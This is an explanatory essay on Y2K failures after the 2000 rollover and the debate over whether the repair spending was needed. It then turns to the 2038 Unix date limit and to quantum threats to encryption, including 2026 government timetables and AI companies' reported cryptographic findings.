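The most serious military failure came from a Y2K repair. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that a ground station for American spy satellites failed at 7 p.m. Washington time on 31 December, which was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the time many military systems use. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2000) announced the next day that it had never lost control of the satellites. The satellites kept sending data, but the station could not process it.

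Engineers had tested the repair in sections, because a complete test would have required them to stop a system that ran day and night. Each section passed, but the Department of Defense explained on 13 January that one section did not work with another, and nobody had run the two together before the rollover (DoD, 2000).

Staff had planned and rehearsed a manual fallback for the satellite system. Murray (2000), in *Defense*, reported that the outage lasted about three hours. But at a briefing on 4 January (DoD, 2000), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that the fallback was working by 11.45 p.m., nearly five hours after the failure. The fallback handled about half the normal load at first and about 90 per cent once staff had practised. The normal system returned late on Sunday, 2 January. Hamre admitted that some of the data "is lost forever", according to Aviation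 Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says*.

Officials judged the loss insignificant because other intelligence systems, including the missile-warning satellites, worked throughout. Those systems did not depend on the faulty repair. A second station with the same repair would probably have failed at the same moment.

A reporter asked Bacon why the department had not planned a short outage for a full test, if other systems could cover for this one. He replied that officials had expected the repair to work and preferred to keep the data coming in. The manual fallback could not have kept data flowing during a test, because it used the same components. A test would therefore have lost some data too, but the department could have chosen a quiet day for it, whereas the actual failure came during a worldwide alert for terrorism.

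The department had repaired 2,101 mission-critical systems, and Hamre reported only this one significant failure. That is a rate of about 0.05 per cent, but it applies to repaired systems with trained staff standing by.

### Other failures, by mechanism

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed incidents from the United States and more than 70 other countries and territories. Most of the examples below come from its list. The last two are not on it, because the committee published its final report on 29 February 2000, the day of the Montreal failure.

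| Type of failure | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | Godiva, a chocolate shop in New York | Tills and other systems failed for up to three hours |
| Stopped machine | Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed; staff worked by hand until 19 January |
| Silent wrong result | Tokushima University, Japan | A bone-density device miscalculated patients' ages |
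| Silent wrong result | Indiana | Some driving licences had an expiry date one year too late |
| Failed repair | Manatee County, Florida | 20,000 customers received their utility bills a month late |
| Failed repair | Milwaukee | A software update put so many errors in a telephone directory that the publisher reprinted a section |
| Late failure, 29 February 2000 | Montreal | The tax system read the date as 1 March 1900 and miscalculated interest |
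| Late failure, 31 December 2000 | Norway | All 29 trains of a new model refused to run |

Stopped machines were the easiest failures to notice and often the easiest to get working again. Hamre said the armed forces had perhaps a dozen or two minor faults, most commonly a computer that malfunctioned at midnight and worked normally after a restart. The British card terminals that stopped in December worked again without repair once the new year began.

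The Tokushima device made the same kind of error as the Sheffield program. Bone density falls with age, so doctors compare a patient's result with what is normal for that age, and a wrong age can make bones look healthier or weaker than they are. The list does not record whether this affected anyone's treatment.

The failed repairs support Jones's warning that programmers would introduce new errors while removing old ones. Testing also caused trouble in Charlotte, North Carolina, where the emergency telephone system broke down during Y2K tests on 29 December 1999.

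### Leap day and day 366

Some programs did not treat 2000 as a leap year. On 29 February, they either rejected the date or moved to 1 March a day early. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, a baggage program did not recognise the date, so passengers had to leave the kerbside desks and queue inside. In Japan, the fault caused 43 weather-bureau computers to give inaccurate readings.

A program could get through leap day and still fail ten months later if it numbered the days of the year and stopped at 365. Hamre had warned about this in January. The Norwegian trains failed on day 366 because their onboard computers treated the date as invalid. Engineers got them running by setting the onboard clocks back a month, and the railway used older trains on some routes. The same kind of fault had stopped two aluminium smelters on the last day of 1996, but the trains were so new that they had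 probably never run on day 366 before.

The trains were a clear common-mode failure because every train of that model failed on the same day. Trains of a different design took over. The next day, many tills in the 7-Eleven chain stopped accepting cards because they read 2001 as 1901, although they had handled 2000 correctly. A repair that recognised only the year 00 could produce this error.

By 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year, few organisations had extra staff waiting. The failures were still minor, which suggests that special precautions were not the only reason the first rollover had gone well. But far fewer programs count the days of the year than use the year itself, and many owners had already tested for day 366.

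### Why nobody has a good count

A failure entered the public record only if someone noticed it, blamed it on the date and reported it:

reported failures = actual failures × share noticed × share correctly blamed on the date × share reported

If each of the three shares were a half, the record would contain one failure in eight. The shares also differed greatly between types of failure. Customers noticed within minutes when a till stopped working, but the Sheffield program was still giving wrong results when the Senate committee finished its report.

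The committee pointed out that companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. Britain was one of the 32 countries that had reported no problems to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, but the committee cited surveys in which about 5 per cent of private British firms had computer failures. In a country with a million firms, that would be 50,000 firms. The surveys may also have counted ordinary faults, so the true number could be far from both zero and 50,000.

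Secrecy hid other failures. Hamre said the Pentagon would not normally have discussed the satellite system, and did so only because it had promised to be open about Y2K. According to CBS News, it had never before publicly admitted a breakdown in its spy satellites. Even a willing organisation could be slow to report. At 9.30 that evening, two and a half hours after the station failed, the admiral in charge of Y2K monitoring told reporters there had been no problems, because nobody had yet told him about the failure.

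The committee's list also includes entries that it should not. The committee compiled the list from news services and other sources, and could not verify every incident or link every one to Y2K. South Korea appears twice under different names, and both entries include failures in apartment heating and at an aluminium plant. One American entry is the bankruptcy of a clothing chain that had spent heavily on Y2K repairs, which is a cost of preparing rather than a computer failure.

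The uncertainty matters most for two entries about electricity, which are cascading failures on transmission lines in Pakistan and a system failure that cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45 per cent. If date faults caused these failures, they were much closer to the feared blackout than the monitoring faults at nuclear plants elsewhere. The list gives no evidence of the cause, and power systems in both countries could fail for many other reasons.

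### Severity, timing and the systems already repaired

Even an incomplete record can show whether some kinds of disaster happened, because a long national blackout or the collapse of a banking system would have been impossible to hide. The record is much less reliable for small errors in payrolls, medical calculations and databases, which could continue for months.

Many clocks failed together at midnight, but the harm did not all come at once. Failures were closest together among units of the same product, such as the Norwegian trains. Different products failed at different times, one at midnight, another when it printed a monthly bill, and another only on the 366th day of the year. Some failures did spread, as when a bank's date fault delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, though only by a day.

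These failures cannot show how bad the repaired faults would have been, because organisations repaired their most important systems first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 faults are dangerous. If organisations repair 99 per cent of the dangerous faults and half of the others, one dangerous fault and 450 minor ones remain. Someone who looked only at the remaining faults would conclude that about 0.2 per cent of the original faults were dangerous, when the actual share was 10 per cent.

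Equipment that owners knew to be faulty but had not yet replaced is more informative, because it shows what happened when date faults were left in place. Officials in Kingston, Jamaica, knew that 35 traffic lights were not ready for 2000. Eight of them, or about 23 per cent, stopped working at the rollover. The other 27 kept running, so even a confirmed date fault did not always stop a machine. A failure rate for payroll programs or power stations cannot be inferred from one city's traffic lights.

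## Countries and firms that did little: was the repair work necessary?

Kingston's traffic lights showed what happened to known faults in one city. Some critics of the repair effort thought whole countries had left their faults in place, which would provide a much larger test. Gartner had expected two-thirds of organisations in Russia and China to have a critical failure. In September 1999 the Senate's Y2K committee was still particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. All three began 2000 about as smoothly as the United States.

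This puzzled the people who had worked on the repairs. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a New York Times News Service article from January 2000, quotes a Morgan Stanley manager who worked with an international banking group as saying the question was "plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it".

### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

Quiggin gave the fullest sceptical answer in 2005. He had already inferred from the quiet months of 1999 that little would go wrong, and now he could use the outcome as well. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

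- Italy, Eastern Europe and most small businesses did little about Y2K.
- Italy, at least, relied on much the same technology as the countries that did a great deal.
- None of them had significant trouble.
- Most of the spending elsewhere was therefore wasted, and most organisations could have chosen fix on failure.

He made an exception for the few mission-critical systems that must respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. Repairs to a program that runs at intervals, such as a monthly payroll, could wait until it failed.

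### What Italy and Russia did

Italy looked unprepared. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British campaign group, advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year.

*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes repair work in Italy that outsiders had missed. The national coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months, but when he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses, apparently without anyone telling the government. Motorola, for example, paid overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

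Critics quoted £1.6 million as the Italian government's Y2K spending. Goodwin's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported Gartner's explanation that this was only the running cost of the coordination office. International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated that Italian businesses and public bodies spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone, about a thousand times as much.

American officials learned of this work only in the autumn of 1999. Their embassies had asked multinational companies about the local utilities they relied on for electricity and water, and the companies were not very worried. By November the US government expected few significant disruptions abroad and decided not to evacuate its citizens. Earlier assessments had relied too much on what governments were visibly doing.

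Russia did spend much less, but it also made repairs. In spring 1999, engineers learned that the systems monitoring reactors in Russia and Ukraine were not ready for 2000. Shutting the reactors down would have been risky, because the other power stations could not supply both the reactors' cooling systems and the public. American and European organisations helped repair the essential equipment. Automatic controls at coal, oil and gas power stations also had date faults, so operators ran those stations by hand.

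Many organisations set their computer clocks back to an earlier year. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks like this. A rollback works as long as nobody needs the correct year from the machine. For example, a pump can run with its clock set to 1972, but a bank needs the correct year on its customers' statements. The committee expected the owners to need permanent repairs later.

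South Korea is weak evidence for either side. The Conversation mentioned it in 2019 as a country that had supposedly done little, but gave no figure for its spending. Thomas listed some failures there: a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and about 900 families lost their heating. In Italy, courthouse computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a hundred years.

Even allowing for unreported failures, Quiggin was right that these countries had no major disruption. But Italy did repair its critical systems, and Quiggin himself wrote that it repaired only those, which is close to the policy he recommended. Italy's experience therefore supports a narrower repair programme but does not show what would have happened without one.

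### Spending per telephone

The International Y2K Cooperation Center knew that critics were comparing countries' spending and asking why the cheap programmes had worked as well as the expensive ones. It replied with a "Y2K Spending Index" for 50 countries. Nobody knew how many digital systems each country had, so the Center used telephone lines as a rough substitute:

index = Y2K spending in 1999 ÷ number of telephone lines

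| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

The United States spent 340 times as much as Venezuela in total, but only about five times as much per line. Sweden had the highest index, at $318, and Bulgaria the lowest, at $2. The Center concluded that the real range of spending was "much less than appears". It also found that spending per line was generally higher in countries with more telephones per person, which it took to be more dependent on computers. These countries had more interconnected systems, which were harder to repair, and had started work before the tools became cheap.

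A ratio of 159 to 1 between Sweden and Bulgaria is still very large. Some of it probably reflects programmers' wages, which were much lower in Bulgaria. Telephone lines are also a crude measure of date-dependent software, because a line to a flat counts as much as a line to a bank.

Another weakness of the index, which favours the Center's argument, is that it covers only 1999, by which time the early starters had already paid for much of their work. IDC put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy had spent nothing before 1999, the United States would have spent about eight times as much per line, rather than twice as much, as in the index. Italy must have spent something earlier, so the true ratio is lower, but the index probably still understates the gap that critics wanted explained.

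### How much they depended on computers

Defenders of the repairs often said that countries with small repair programmes had fewer computers to fix. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that, if the usual account of Y2K were right, less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied on old mainframes and programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

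That does not describe Russia well. Pozdniakov and Umpleby, in *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, found that Russian companies had few computerised business systems of any age, and that few companies relied on just-in-time deliveries, which a supplier's computer failure can quickly disrupt. Competition was also weak, so a company was unlikely to lose customers over a temporary failure. Koskinen, who had led the American effort, told USINFO that many power and telephone systems abroad used analogue controls, with gauges in place of digital displays. Although old programs were more likely than new ones to have date faults, analogue gauges could not have them.

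Forecasters had known very little about this. Matt Hotle, a research director at Gartner, admitted in *Worldwide Y2k Rings In With No Major Glitches* that "we didn't know what technology was there". Hamre thought the Pentagon might have assumed that the rest of the world did business the way Americans did.

Lower dependence therefore explains much of Russia's easy rollover but less of Italy's. Italy is Quiggin's strongest example among the countries because it had a modern economy, started late and spent less per telephone line than the United States even in 1999.

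### Small firms and other people's repairs

Small businesses are better evidence for Quiggin's argument than any country, because many of them used the same computers as larger firms. The President's Council had expected trouble among small businesses but heard of little, which it explained by quick repairs that nobody noticed. Quiggin pointed out that this amounted to saying that "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they failed, had worked.

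Koskinen partly agreed. He thought many people had improvised repairs at the last minute without much trouble. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, made a similar concession in *Y2K aftermath - Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky*. He wrote that a small firm with a faulty invoicing program could write invoices by hand while it fixed the program.

But these firms also benefited from work that others had done. Let D(own, others) be the damage a firm suffers, given how much repair work it did and how much everyone else did. Comparing careless firms with careful ones in January 2000 measures

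D(little, much) − D(much, much)

This difference was small for many firms. To show that the world's repairs as a whole were unnecessary, Quiggin would need a different comparison:

D(little, little) − D(much, much)

Nobody could observe D(little, little), the case in which both a firm and those it relied on did little, because by January 2000 the banks, telephone companies and software suppliers around every firm had made repairs. Koskinen said that many technology companies had given away software patches. At Cambridge, such patches had fixed the university's scanners and other major equipment. One repair by a manufacturer could protect thousands of customers, including some who had never thought about Y2K.

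Quiggin called this the "herd immunity" argument. It works well for standard products but poorly for programs that a firm had written for itself, because no supplier could patch those. If many small firms ignored their own faulty programs and had no trouble, that supports his view. But it is hard to know how many did nothing. Jamie Love, a guest on Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen*, said that his small organisation had discovered only in December 1999 that some of its internet server software would not work properly in January. It switched programs in time, but an outsider could easily have counted it among the firms that did little.

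### Could everyone have waited?

Quiggin had two answers to the claim that late starters had relied on other people's work. He argued that if safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as campaigners had said, no country could have avoided the job by borrowing another's results. He also asked why, if borrowing did work, Australia had not followed Italy's example.

The campaigners had overestimated how much each owner would have to check. About a year of tests had found no problem with lifts, so late starters could largely ignore them. Umpleby reported that only six to eight manufacturers made SCADA systems, which monitor and control power networks, pipelines and chemical plants. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the systems at risk and how to fix them. An owner could look up a model number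 instead of testing the machine. This answers Quiggin's objection for standard equipment, though a company with its own software still had to search the code.

His question about Australia is harder to answer. Repairs became much cheaper as tools improved, and Australia was a small part of the world market. It could have saved money by free-riding, letting American banks and manufacturers pay to develop the tools and then buying them in 1999, though this may be unfair.

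Starting late also requires someone else to go first. According to the Center, the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not wait. Koskinen said that American agencies had begun coordinated work in 1995 and were still working as fast as they could in mid-1999. He thought the major banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999.

Nobody in 1997 could count on the tools either, because forecasters expected repairs to become more expensive. Waiting was a small risk for a firm with a few office computers, but it would have been a large one for an Australian bank with millions of lines of its own code, even if American banks had already done their repairs.

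### Real faults and possible disasters

People arguing about Y2K often treat three questions with different answers as one: whether the faults were real, whether they would have caused a disaster, and whether all the money was worth spending.

The faults were real. In mid-1998 the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual. Thomas reports that the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped without repair. A senior manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, told Goodwin that the tills and crucial parts of the supply chain "would have stopped dead".

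It is much less certain that such failures would have added up to a disaster. Koskinen believed that if work had stopped in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000, and banks would have struggled to work out what they owed. He had spoken to many of the people running these systems, but they were judging their own projects. He also did not estimate how long the systems would have been down, and closing the stock exchange for two days would have done far less harm than closing it for two months.

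Thomas's defence has a similar limitation. He argues that repairs prevented tens of thousands of failures and gives many convincing examples of faults found in tests. His list of failures after the rollover is less reliable. It includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but most of the known faults at nuclear plants affected only monitoring or data transfer. He also accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat, and that systems were less dependent on each other than people had feared. Supply chains had enough slack to absorb some failures.

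Quiggin wanted a vigorous repair effort for mission-critical systems. He and Thomas would therefore both have repaired the systems most likely to cause a disaster, but they disagree about how many there were. Quiggin's test is whether a program must respond continuously, which leaves out some dangerous programs. The Sheffield laboratory's screening program did not need to respond continuously, so by his test its repair could have waited until it failed. It gave women wrong results for 20 weeks before anyone corrected it.

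Fix on failure is safe only if the owner will notice the failure quickly and can wait for the repair. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems wrote in a comment on Quiggin's retrospective that blood samples perish and some tests are urgent, so if all of a laboratory's instruments failed together, patients could come to harm before the repair was finished. Most office equipment, such as a fax machine with the wrong date, meets both conditions.

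### The value of one more check

Repairing a bank's main systems can be well worth the money even if checking its fax machines is not. Suppose a check costs *c*, the chance that it finds a fault is *p*, and the fault would cause a loss of *l* if nobody found it in time. The check is worth its cost if

c < p × l

At Kraft, about 0.4 per cent of factory controllers had date faults. If each check cost, say, £200, it would be worthwhile only where a controller's failure would cost more than £50,000 (200 ÷ 0.004). Stopping a food production line might well cost that much, but a broken microwave would not. Quiggin recalled that the official advice to a government body on whose board he sat included checking even the microwaves. The body mostly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically on dates. He persuaded it to put some of the effort into general risk management instead.

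The possibility of common-mode failure raises *l*, because repairs take longer when everyone needs them at once. This was the best reason to check more than usual, but it could not justify checking equipment that nobody would miss for a week.

According to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*, IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and concluded that the world had overspent by $66–76 billion, including up to $41 billion in the United States. This was 21 to 24 per cent of IDC's world total of $320 billion, and up to 31 per cent of US spending. Even by this critical estimate, organisations had spent at least three-quarters of the world total usefully.

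However, IDC made a serious mistake in using Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened in the United States, Britain and Sweden. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that those economies were "much less dependent on technology than we are", as Barton reported in the NZ Herald. IDC also counted contingency plans and extra staff on New Year's weekend as part of the overspending. These were precautions against possible failures, so a quiet weekend does not prove that the money was wasted.

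Guenier compared the repair work to fire insurance, which people do not regret buying just because their house is still standing. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that the work was worth its cost, because a householder can pay too much for insurance. Guenier also thought it significant that insurance companies would hardly cover Y2K. They had good reason to refuse even if the expected damage was small, because insurers rely on customers claiming at different times, and a date fault could have made thousands claim at once.

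Defenders also pointed out that the spending was affordable. Umpleby put most organisations' repair costs at less than 1 per cent of their operating revenue. IDC calculated that Y2K would account for only 3 per cent of the world's spending on information technology between 1995 and 2001, according to ESJ's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998). But even a small share of a large budget can be wasted, and firms often found the money by putting off other projects, so they also went without whatever those projects would have achieved.

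Spending per employee could vary widely between organisations. The Inter-American Development Bank had fewer than 2,500 employees and needed $17 million to prepare, or more than $6,800 per employee. Cambridge University, with 7,000 staff, spent less than £29 per head. A bank depends on dates much more than a university does, and the two totals may count different things. Still, the comparison shows how little an organisation could spend if it first asked which failures would matter.

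### Who would take the blame

Managers did not share equally in the costs and benefits of Y2K, and Quiggin thought this explained the overspending better than consultants' greed did. The table shows the choice a manager faced before the rollover.

| Manager's choice | If systems fail | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | "We did all we could" | Credit for a successful project |
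| Fix on failure | Blame for ignoring a famous warning | Modest savings and little credit |

Repairing everything is the safer choice for the manager in both columns, even if it is bad for the organisation. Koskinen described the same pressure when he defended the spending. He said that an executive whose company failed in January 2000 could not have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." This explains well why executives spent so much, but it does not show that their companies benefited.

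The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand the date fault, and Quiggin expected them to have no sympathy for a firm that had ignored it. In July 1999 Congress passed the Y2K Act to discourage frivolous lawsuits and encourage companies to settle problems out of court, but by then most large organisations had been working on repairs for years. Overspending carried much less legal risk. Goodwin reported in January 2000 that some American businesses were threatening to sue their suppliers for selling them unnecessary repairs, but Quiggin later found that nobody had been held to account in court.

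Auditors and suppliers added to the pressure. In an article that the Gulf Times reprinted in 2019, Thomas recalled that auditors refused to approve companies' accounts without credible assurance that they would survive beyond January 2000. In his 2017 lecture, he said that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so their customers had to buy replacements to satisfy the auditors.

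Competition probably limited the waste among firms, but government departments had no competitors. Brown and Campbell expected firms in competitive markets to accept the risk of some failures, because these firms could not easily pass the cost of extra precautions on to customers.

Quiggin went further and argued that only English-speaking countries had widespread public concern and a large, systematic official response. He attributed this to their shared news and similar negligence laws. Spending in some other countries does not fit this explanation well. Sweden spent the most per telephone line of any country in the Center's index, and the Senate committee noted that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Dependence on computers explains these cases better. Fear of lawsuits may still have raised American spending.

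### Later judgements

The people who made the decisions had few regrets. Hoffman and King (2000), in *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, asked a dozen senior executives and computing professionals whether American companies had overspent, and they answered with a firm no. Guenier was less sure. He found it hard to believe that every organisation had finished on time and missed nothing important, and conceded that "perhaps companies did spend too much". He also knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more, as some should have done if the risk was turning out smaller than expected.

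Ten years after the rollover, CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* reported that most software had needed no changes, but in many cases programmers had learned this only by checking. A speaker on RNZ (2019) took the experience of Russia and Italy as a sign that the danger "may not have been so bad", then added that American systems were more complicated. Thomas wrote the same year that people who had worked nights and weekends on the repairs were angry when others treated their success as proof that there had been no threat.

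In his 25-year retrospective, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind. He now accepted that, for programmers in large organisations with critical systems, the repairs had been a success. But he complained that the same approach had wasted a lot of time and money for everyone else, including small businesses that paid for experts they did not need. Thomas had already acknowledged that some suppliers sold their customers unnecessary upgrades.

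Neither of them could say how much of the money went on such things, because governments never tried to find out. Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion, though Quiggin suspected this figure was too high. The official report on its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

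## Two later predictions: the 2038 date limit and quantum attacks on encryption

Governments and firms now face a similar decision about two other shared faults. Many computers will reach a date limit in January 2038, and programmers know the exact second. A large enough quantum computer could break encryption that banks, websites and governments rely on, but nobody knows whether or when anyone will build one.

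### The count that runs out in 2038

Computers that run Unix, an operating system from around 1970, or one of its many descendants keep time by counting seconds. The count started at the beginning of 1 January 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the modern equivalent of Greenwich time. Many older programs store it as a signed 32-bit number, which has 32 binary digits and uses one of them for the plus or minus sign. The other 31 digits can count up to

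2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds = 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds

The count will reach this limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later it will typically wrap to its lowest negative value, which represents 13 December 1901. Programs that calculate future dates can fail much earlier. One that calculates the date of the last payment on a 30-year mortgage could have reached the limit in January 2008.

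Programmers can remove the limit by storing the count in 64 binary digits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. Modern operating systems do this, but a new computer may still run an old program, or read a file or database that has room for only 32 digits. All the programs that share the data must then change at the same time, as with date expansion. Equipment with a long working life, such as industrial controllers, is also at risk if nobody can update its software.

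Similar counters have already run out. NASA lost contact with its Deep Impact space probe in August 2013, when a 32-bit count of tenths of a second since the start of 2000 reached its limit. On 1 January 2022, the malware scanner in Microsoft's Exchange mail software failed because it stored the date and time as one signed 32-bit number. In that format, one minute past midnight was 2,201,010,001, which exceeded the maximum of 2,147,483,647. Another kind of date fault stopped every Talgo Avril train in Spain on 1 January 2025, and engineers had a fix by the next day. As with the Norwegian trains of 2000, one fault disabled every unit of a product, usually for a short time.

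The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote in its final report that 2038 was "not expected to cause pervasive problems". It reasoned that Y2K came from a widespread programming habit, whereas the 2038 limit was specific to particular software systems. This makes repairs easier, because an operating system's supplier can correct the clock for many programs at once. But every system that uses the same clock design has the same fault, and relatives of Unix have since spread to phones, network equipment and many embedded systems.

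The timing will also be worse than in 2000. Y2K arrived one time zone at a time, on a holiday weekend when many offices and factories had closed. The 2038 limit will arrive everywhere at the same instant, so engineers in Europe won't be able to learn from earlier failures in New Zealand. It will be just after noon on a Tuesday in Tokyo and late on Monday evening in New York.

### Y2K repairs that expired in 2020

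The committee's other reason for optimism was that publicity about Y2K had taught people to look out for such dates. The committee had also warned that windowing, the repair that infers the century from a pivot year, might fail as the pivot approached. Some repaired systems used 2020 as the pivot, so that year was a test of whether people had remembered.

Microsoft's old calendar program Schedule+ had a window from 1920 to 2019, so it could not accept a date in 2020. On 1 January 2020, parking meters in New York and other cities stopped accepting bank cards, and technicians had to update them one by one. About 5,000 cash registers in Poland stopped printing dates properly. A pivot of 20 would produce these failures, but so would a built-in end date of 2019, so some may have had nothing to do with Y2K repairs.

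A programmer who chose a pivot of 20 in 1999 gained two decades and could expect someone to replace the program by then, just as programmers in the 1960s had assumed when they used two-digit years. The failures of 2020 therefore weaken the committee's argument from awareness, but they did little harm, which supports its forecast that later date limits would cause only limited trouble.

### How one machine could break several kinds of encryption

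When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that other people can read. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each private key has a matching public key that anyone may see. Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to do the reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key.

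In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could find them, by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take successive powers of 7 and write down the remainder when each is divided by 15:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The pattern repeats every four steps, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. That number equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest factor that 15 shares with 48 is 3, and the largest it shares with 50 is 5, which gives 15 = 3 × 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats, but a large quantum computer could do so efficiently.

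Shor's method also solves the mathematical problems behind Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternatives to RSA. Vought (2026), who directs the US government's budget office, told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* to treat all three as vulnerable. He added that a quantum computer could let an attacker impersonate people and devices, because digital signatures use the same mathematics. Nobody is known to have a quantum computer capable of these attacks, but he thought one might exist "in the coming decade".

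This would be a common-mode failure, so keeping elliptic-curve encryption as a backup for RSA would not help. A better safeguard is a hybrid, which combines an old method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an attacker must break both. Vought allowed agencies to use hybrids but called them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

### Data copied now and read later

An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message today, store it and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, gave this as a reason to replace the old methods early. Suppose an organisation needs *y* years to finish replacing its encryption, its data must stay secret for *x* years after it sends them, and a powerful enough machine arrives in *z* years. Some of its secrets are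 exposed if

x + y > z

For example, if a hospital finishes replacing its encryption in 2035 and must protect its records for 20 years, the records are safe only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before 2055. The hospital would therefore need to make the switch long before anyone builds such a computer.

Digital signatures are less urgent, because an attacker cannot forge one until a capable quantum computer exists. Long-lived equipment is an exception, because a device bought in 2026 may use a signature method to check software updates that its owner may be unable to change later. The NSA (2026), the US agency that protects classified government systems, warned that some owners might have to replace the hardware, as some had to with Y2K chips that nobody could reprogram.

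### The deadlines

Quantum attacks on encryption have no natural start date, so governments have set their own deadlines. The executive order covers the most important federal systems. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out a wider timetable for NIST, the US standards agency, on 27 October. The nearest deadline applies to national security systems, as reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives the British target.

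| Systems | Requirement or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Next deadline under the NSA's rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Most important US federal systems | New methods for agreeing keys | 31 December 2030 |
| British organisations with high-value data or critical systems | Highest-priority work finished | 1 January 2031 |
| Most important US federal systems | New digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
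| Other US federal systems | Full replacement | 2035 |
| Anyone following NIST standards | Old methods deprecated, then disallowed | After 2030, then after 2035 |

Even 2035 may be ambitious. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST estimates that adoption could take 10 to 20 years. NIST published the first three new standards in August 2024, so adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044 if counted from then.

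### The warnings of late 2026

Two pieces of news within three days cast doubt on these timetables, and many people confused the two. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main replacement standards. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its new standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to them (Woollacott, 2026).

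The research still shows that if everyone moves from RSA and elliptic curves to lattice-based cryptography, a serious flaw in it would become the new common cause of failure. NIST has one signature standard with a different mathematical basis, which Vought described as a robust fallback, but its signatures are larger and slower to make.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the systems. The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether an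 attacker would need a quantum computer.

The most important missing fact is whether the attack needs a quantum computer, because an attack that works on ordinary computers could begin long before 2030. Soghoian (2026) collected outsiders' guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an ordinary attack on common elliptic curves. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that nobody can upgrade yet. Longer RSA keys would be little help against a large quantum computer, so this advice fits Valsorda's reading but does not prove it. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

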